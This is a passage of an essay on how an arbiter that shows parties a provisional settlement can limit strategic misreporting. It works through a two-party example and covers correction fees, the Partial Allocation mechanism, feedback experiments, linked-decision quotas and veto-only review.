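This method does not prevent the lie. Soumalias and colleagues argue that their students have little reason to misreport, but that argument requires so many students that none of them can affect the price of a course. It does not apply to Ana and Ben, who each affect the outcome a great deal. Even in the large market, researchers found a possible manipulation of the original Wharton system in 2023, and Soumalias and colleagues added a safeguard against it to their own system.

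They also considered using their models only to suggest corrections, which students could accept or reject. They decided against it because reviewing suggestions for dozens of courses might be too demanding and could introduce new mistakes. That objection is weaker for Ana, who has far fewer entries to review. She also needs a way to volunteer facts, because no choice between shares of X and Y would reveal her deadline.

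### Charging for corrections

Steven Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals can cheaply separate people with a real grievance from those who merely dislike the result, because the losing side often knows whether the court made a mistake. If the appeal court can often tell as well, only people who lost through an error expect to win on appeal. When an appeal costs the right amount, only they find it worthwhile, and the legal system corrects errors without rehearing every case.

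Suppose a correction costs Ana a fee that hurts her as much as losing 10 points. If her record is accurate, the fee deters her from claiming 41, since she would gain only 4.6 points. If the arbiter has reversed her weights, she will pay the fee, because an honest correction gains her 45 points. But the lie gains her almost 50 for the same fee, so she still does better by lying.

The fee deters corrections that are worth little to the party, whether or not they are true. If the arbiter had missed a real outside offer worth 50, correcting the record would gain Ana only 5 points, and the fee would deter her. It would not deter her from inventing an offer worth 80, which would gain her 20. Shavell's argument depends on a court that can recognise errors. An arbiter can recognise errors about offers, and could refund the fee when a letter supports the claim, but it usually can't recognise errors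 about weights. A monetary fee is also a greater burden on a poorer party.

Charging Ana for the points Ben loses through her correction sounds fairer, and it would deter her from lying if her record were accurate, because claiming 41 would take 9 points from Ben and gain her less than 5. The charge fails when the arbiter has reversed her weights. Ben gets only 50 points in that provisional settlement, and both the honest correction and the lie give him more, so the rule would charge Ana nothing for either. The charge needs a baseline that doesn't depend on the arbiter's mistake.

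### Making honesty the best policy

An arbiter can remove the incentive to lie by using a strategy-proof rule. Letting Ana choose first is strategy-proof, but she would take everything. Dividing each good in half is also strategy-proof, because the division doesn't depend on what the parties report. It gives each of them 50 points but loses the gains from trade that they went to the arbiter to find.

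The Partial Allocation mechanism, from Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel's *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012), keeps some of those gains. It starts with the Nash division but lets each party keep only a fraction of its share. The fraction depends on how much better off the other party would be if this party weren't there. Ben would get both goods and 100 points without Ana, but the Nash division gives him 60, so she keeps 60 percent of X. By the same reasoning, Ben keeps 70 percent of Y. The arbiter discards the rest, and each ends up with 42 points.

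To see why Ana can't gain by lying, let $s$ be the division that the arbiter computes from the reports. Her final score is

$$u_A(s)\times\frac{u_B(s)}{100}$$

where $u_A$ is what the division is truly worth to her and $u_B$ is its value to Ben according to his report. Apart from the 100, this is exactly the product that the Nash rule maximises when her report is true. A false report makes the arbiter maximise something else, which can only leave her with the same score or a lower one. Seeing the provisional settlement doesn't help her, provided that her correction doesn't change what Ben goes on to report.

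| Ana's recorded weights | Nash rule: Ana, Ben | Partial Allocation: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 35 and 65 (uncorrected error) | 25, 50 | 12.5, 27.1 |
| 70 and 30 (the truth) | 70, 60 | 42, 42 |
| 41 and 59 (the lie) | 74.6, 50.9 | 37.9, 25.4 |

Ana now gets more by telling the truth than by lying. But both she and Ben would do better under the Nash rule, whether or not Ana lied, or by splitting both goods in half.

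In a two-party dispute like this one, the arbiter can reduce that loss by computing the Partial Allocation result from the reports and using it only if it gives each party more than 50 points. Otherwise, it divides both goods in half. This rule is still strategy-proof because an honest party always gets whichever result is better for it, while a party that lies gets either 50 points or a Partial Allocation score no higher than it would get by being honest. Ana and Ben would get 50 points each. If her weights were 90 and 10 and his were 10 and 90, they would get 81 each, compared with 90 under the Nash rule.

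Cole and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee two equally placed parties more than three quarters of what the Nash division is worth to each of them. Their own mechanism guarantees each party at least half, and at least about 37 percent however many parties there are. Their second mechanism comes much closer to the Nash division when many people compete for each good, as in Czechoslovakia's sale of shares in 1,491 state firms to its citizens, but a dispute between two people doesn't meet that condition.

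The mechanism also has practical weaknesses in arbitration. Once the arbiter has discarded 40 percent of X, Ana and Ben can both see the waste and have an incentive to share it privately. If they expect to do so, reporting honestly may no longer be their best strategy. Some goods, such as a house, are also hard to discard in part. More importantly, the proof covers weights but not fallbacks, because it assumes that keeping 60 percent of a share is worth 60 percent as much, which isn't true of a party's gain over an outside offer. If Ana had a real offer worth 50, she would rather take it than accept 42 points.

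### Whether people notice that honesty pays

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best choice, but people still have to realise this. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) examines whether seeing provisional results helps people realise it or tempts them to experiment with lies.

Pairs of participants divided 20 units of a good. Each was assigned an ideal amount and earned less the further their share was from it. If both reported an ideal of 10 or less, or both reported 10 or more, each got 10. Otherwise the person whose report was closer to 10 got exactly that amount, and the other got the rest. Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule. In the ordinary version, participants chose their reports without seeing the other's report or the possible outcomes. In the feedback version, each could see the other's current report and the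 outcomes it would lead to, and both could keep adjusting until time ran out.

Feedback raised the share of pairs who reached the rule's intended outcome from 48.7 to 73.6 percent, and the share of honest reports from 35.3 to 50.3 percent. So showing people a result before it is final need not encourage lying if the rule gives them no reason to lie.

A third version of the experiment suggests why it worked. One participant reported first, and the other saw that final report before answering. These second movers chose a report that earned them as much as possible 85.5 percent of the time, but told the truth only 36.8 percent of the time. With the first report fixed, several false answers often paid as well as the true one. With feedback, the other person's report kept changing, and in 73 percent of cases the truth was the only answer that would have done best against everything the participant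 saw, compared with 13 percent for second movers. Brown and colleagues suggest that people learned to be honest by seeing that honest reports did well in changing circumstances.

If that is right, an arbiter with a strategy-proof rule should show Ana how her record would fare against many possible records for Ben, rather than only one provisional settlement. Half the reports in the feedback version were still untrue, which matters if the arbiter will reuse them in another dispute.

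Only 24 people took part in the feedback version, in two sessions. They knew each other's true ideal amounts, and the researchers had told each participant exactly what their own ideal was, so nobody had to discover or correct a mistaken model. The result is also not evidence about the Nash rule, under which Ana would learn by trying different reports that 41 gets her a better outcome than 70.

### Linking many disputes

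An arbiter that deals with the same party many times has another way to discourage lies. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proposed giving each participant a quota for each kind of claim, matched to how often that claim is expected to be true. They proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, the results converge to those that honest reports would produce.

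Suppose Ana runs a business with 20 disputes like this one, each against a different person whose weights are 40 and 60. Everyone knows that her true weights are 70 and 30 in ten of them and 41 and 59 in the other ten, but only she knows which are which. The arbiter requires her to make each claim exactly ten times. If she claims 41 in a dispute where the truth is 70, she gains 4.6 points. But she must then claim 70 in a dispute where the truth is 41, and there she gets only X, which is worth 41 points to her, instead of the 50 she would have earned with a true claim. Together, the two false claims lose her more than 4 points.

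The same quota would limit invented offers. If sellers in her position have a serious rival buyer in about one dispute in five, she can't claim one every time.

Quotas hurt an honest party whose disputes aren't typical. If X matters most to Ana in 12 of the 20 disputes, she has to misreport in two of them. The arbiter also needs the right frequencies in advance. It can't work them out from her past claims if those were strategic, and an error in its estimate would affect all 20 settlements. Quotas can't help a family that divides one inheritance, because they work by linking several disputes. Requiring weights to add up to 100 has a similar but weaker effect within a single dispute, since Ana can't exaggerate her interest in both goods at once. With only two goods, however, it doesn't stop the lie that benefits her most.

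### Discounting corrections that look self-serving

An arbiter might also keep the Nash rule and give less weight to a correction that benefits the party making it. But honest corrections usually benefit that party too, so checking whether Ana benefits does little to distinguish her honest correction from her lie.

Suppose the arbiter averages each correction with its existing record. If it has recorded Ana's weight on X as 35 and she claims 70, it records 52.5, which is enough to give her the right settlement. If she claims 41, it records 38 and she stays at 25 points. This works only until Ana learns how the arbiter discounts her claims. She can then claim 47, which it averages to 41, and collect her 74.6 points.

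Averaging hurts honest parties most when the arbiter's record of their preferences is most inaccurate, because a larger mistake leaves the average further from their true weight. If the arbiter had started with a weight of 5, her honest claim of 70 would average out at 37.5, and she would stay at 25 points.

This problem gets worse as arbiters improve. Suppose ten records in every hundred contain a serious error, everyone affected corrects it honestly, and a tenth of the parties with accurate records file a false correction. The arbiter receives ten honest corrections and nine false ones. If better modelling reduces the errors to one in a hundred, it receives one honest correction and about ten false ones. The arbiter could then reasonably assume, from these numbers alone, that any given correction is false, and it would wrongly doubt the one party it had misrepresented.

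Whether a correction hurts the other side isn't a reliable sign of whether it's true, either. Compared with leaving the arbiter's error in place, reporting a real outside offer leaves Ben with fewer points, while Ana's false 41 doesn't. Harm to the other side can help the arbiter decide which corrections to investigate, but not which to believe.

### Accepting or rejecting without amending

Ana profits from a provisional settlement because she can respond to it with any number she chooses. An arbiter could instead show her the result and let her only accept or reject it. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a similar safeguard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. A "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not change it. Without the power to edit the outcome,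 the judge couldn't steer it towards their own wishes.

Kirneva and Nuñez (2023) give voters a similar choice in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*. An odd number of people vote between two options, and the organiser announces the votes. The organiser then draws just over half of the voters at random and asks them one at a time whether they approve of the winner. The first approval makes the result final. If all of them reject it, a lottery decides, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

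Under ordinary majority voting, everyone may vote for an option they dislike if they expect it to win, since no single vote would change the result. The second stage, confirmation, means that one vote can matter. Suppose three of five voters prefer option A but all five are about to vote for B. If one of the three switches to A, there is a one in ten chance that the organiser draws exactly those three, who would all reject B, and A then has a one in five chance of winning the lottery. Switching therefore gives A a 2 percent chance, compared with none if nobody switches. Kirneva and Nuñez proved that in every equilibrium the majority's preferred option wins and the lottery never takes place.

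So a procedure can show people a result and ask them to confirm it without encouraging false votes. But the proof covers only choices between two options, where nobody can gain by misstating how strongly they feel. Ana's lie works because X and Y can be divided in many ways.

The value of a veto to Ana and Ben depends on what happens after one of them uses it. If a veto means no settlement, Ana will accept the 25 points she gets under her reversed record, because her fallback is 0. If it means dividing both goods in half, she will veto and get 50 points, and Ben will still have his 50. With accurate records and no outside offers, the Nash rule always gives each party at least 50, so neither would have a reason to veto. A veto would then be good evidence of an error in the records.

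The honest party still loses by giving up the power to amend. Ana gets 50 points instead of the 70 she would have received after a correction. If the arbiter had missed a real outside offer worth 72 and awarded her 70, she could veto the award only if doing so freed her to take the offer. Ben would then get nothing, even though a corrected record would have produced a settlement worth 86 to her and 28 to him.

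The arbiter also has to make the veto final. If it recomputes after each rejection and lets Ana reject again, she can keep going until she likes the result, which amounts to amending it slowly. Even a final veto makes it safer to lie in the interview. Without a veto, Ana loses about 44 points compared with honesty if she gives a false 41 and the lie fails. With a veto, she can fall back on the half-and-half division and loses only 20, so the lie becomes worth trying once she is about 81 percent sure of Ben's weights, instead of 90 percent.
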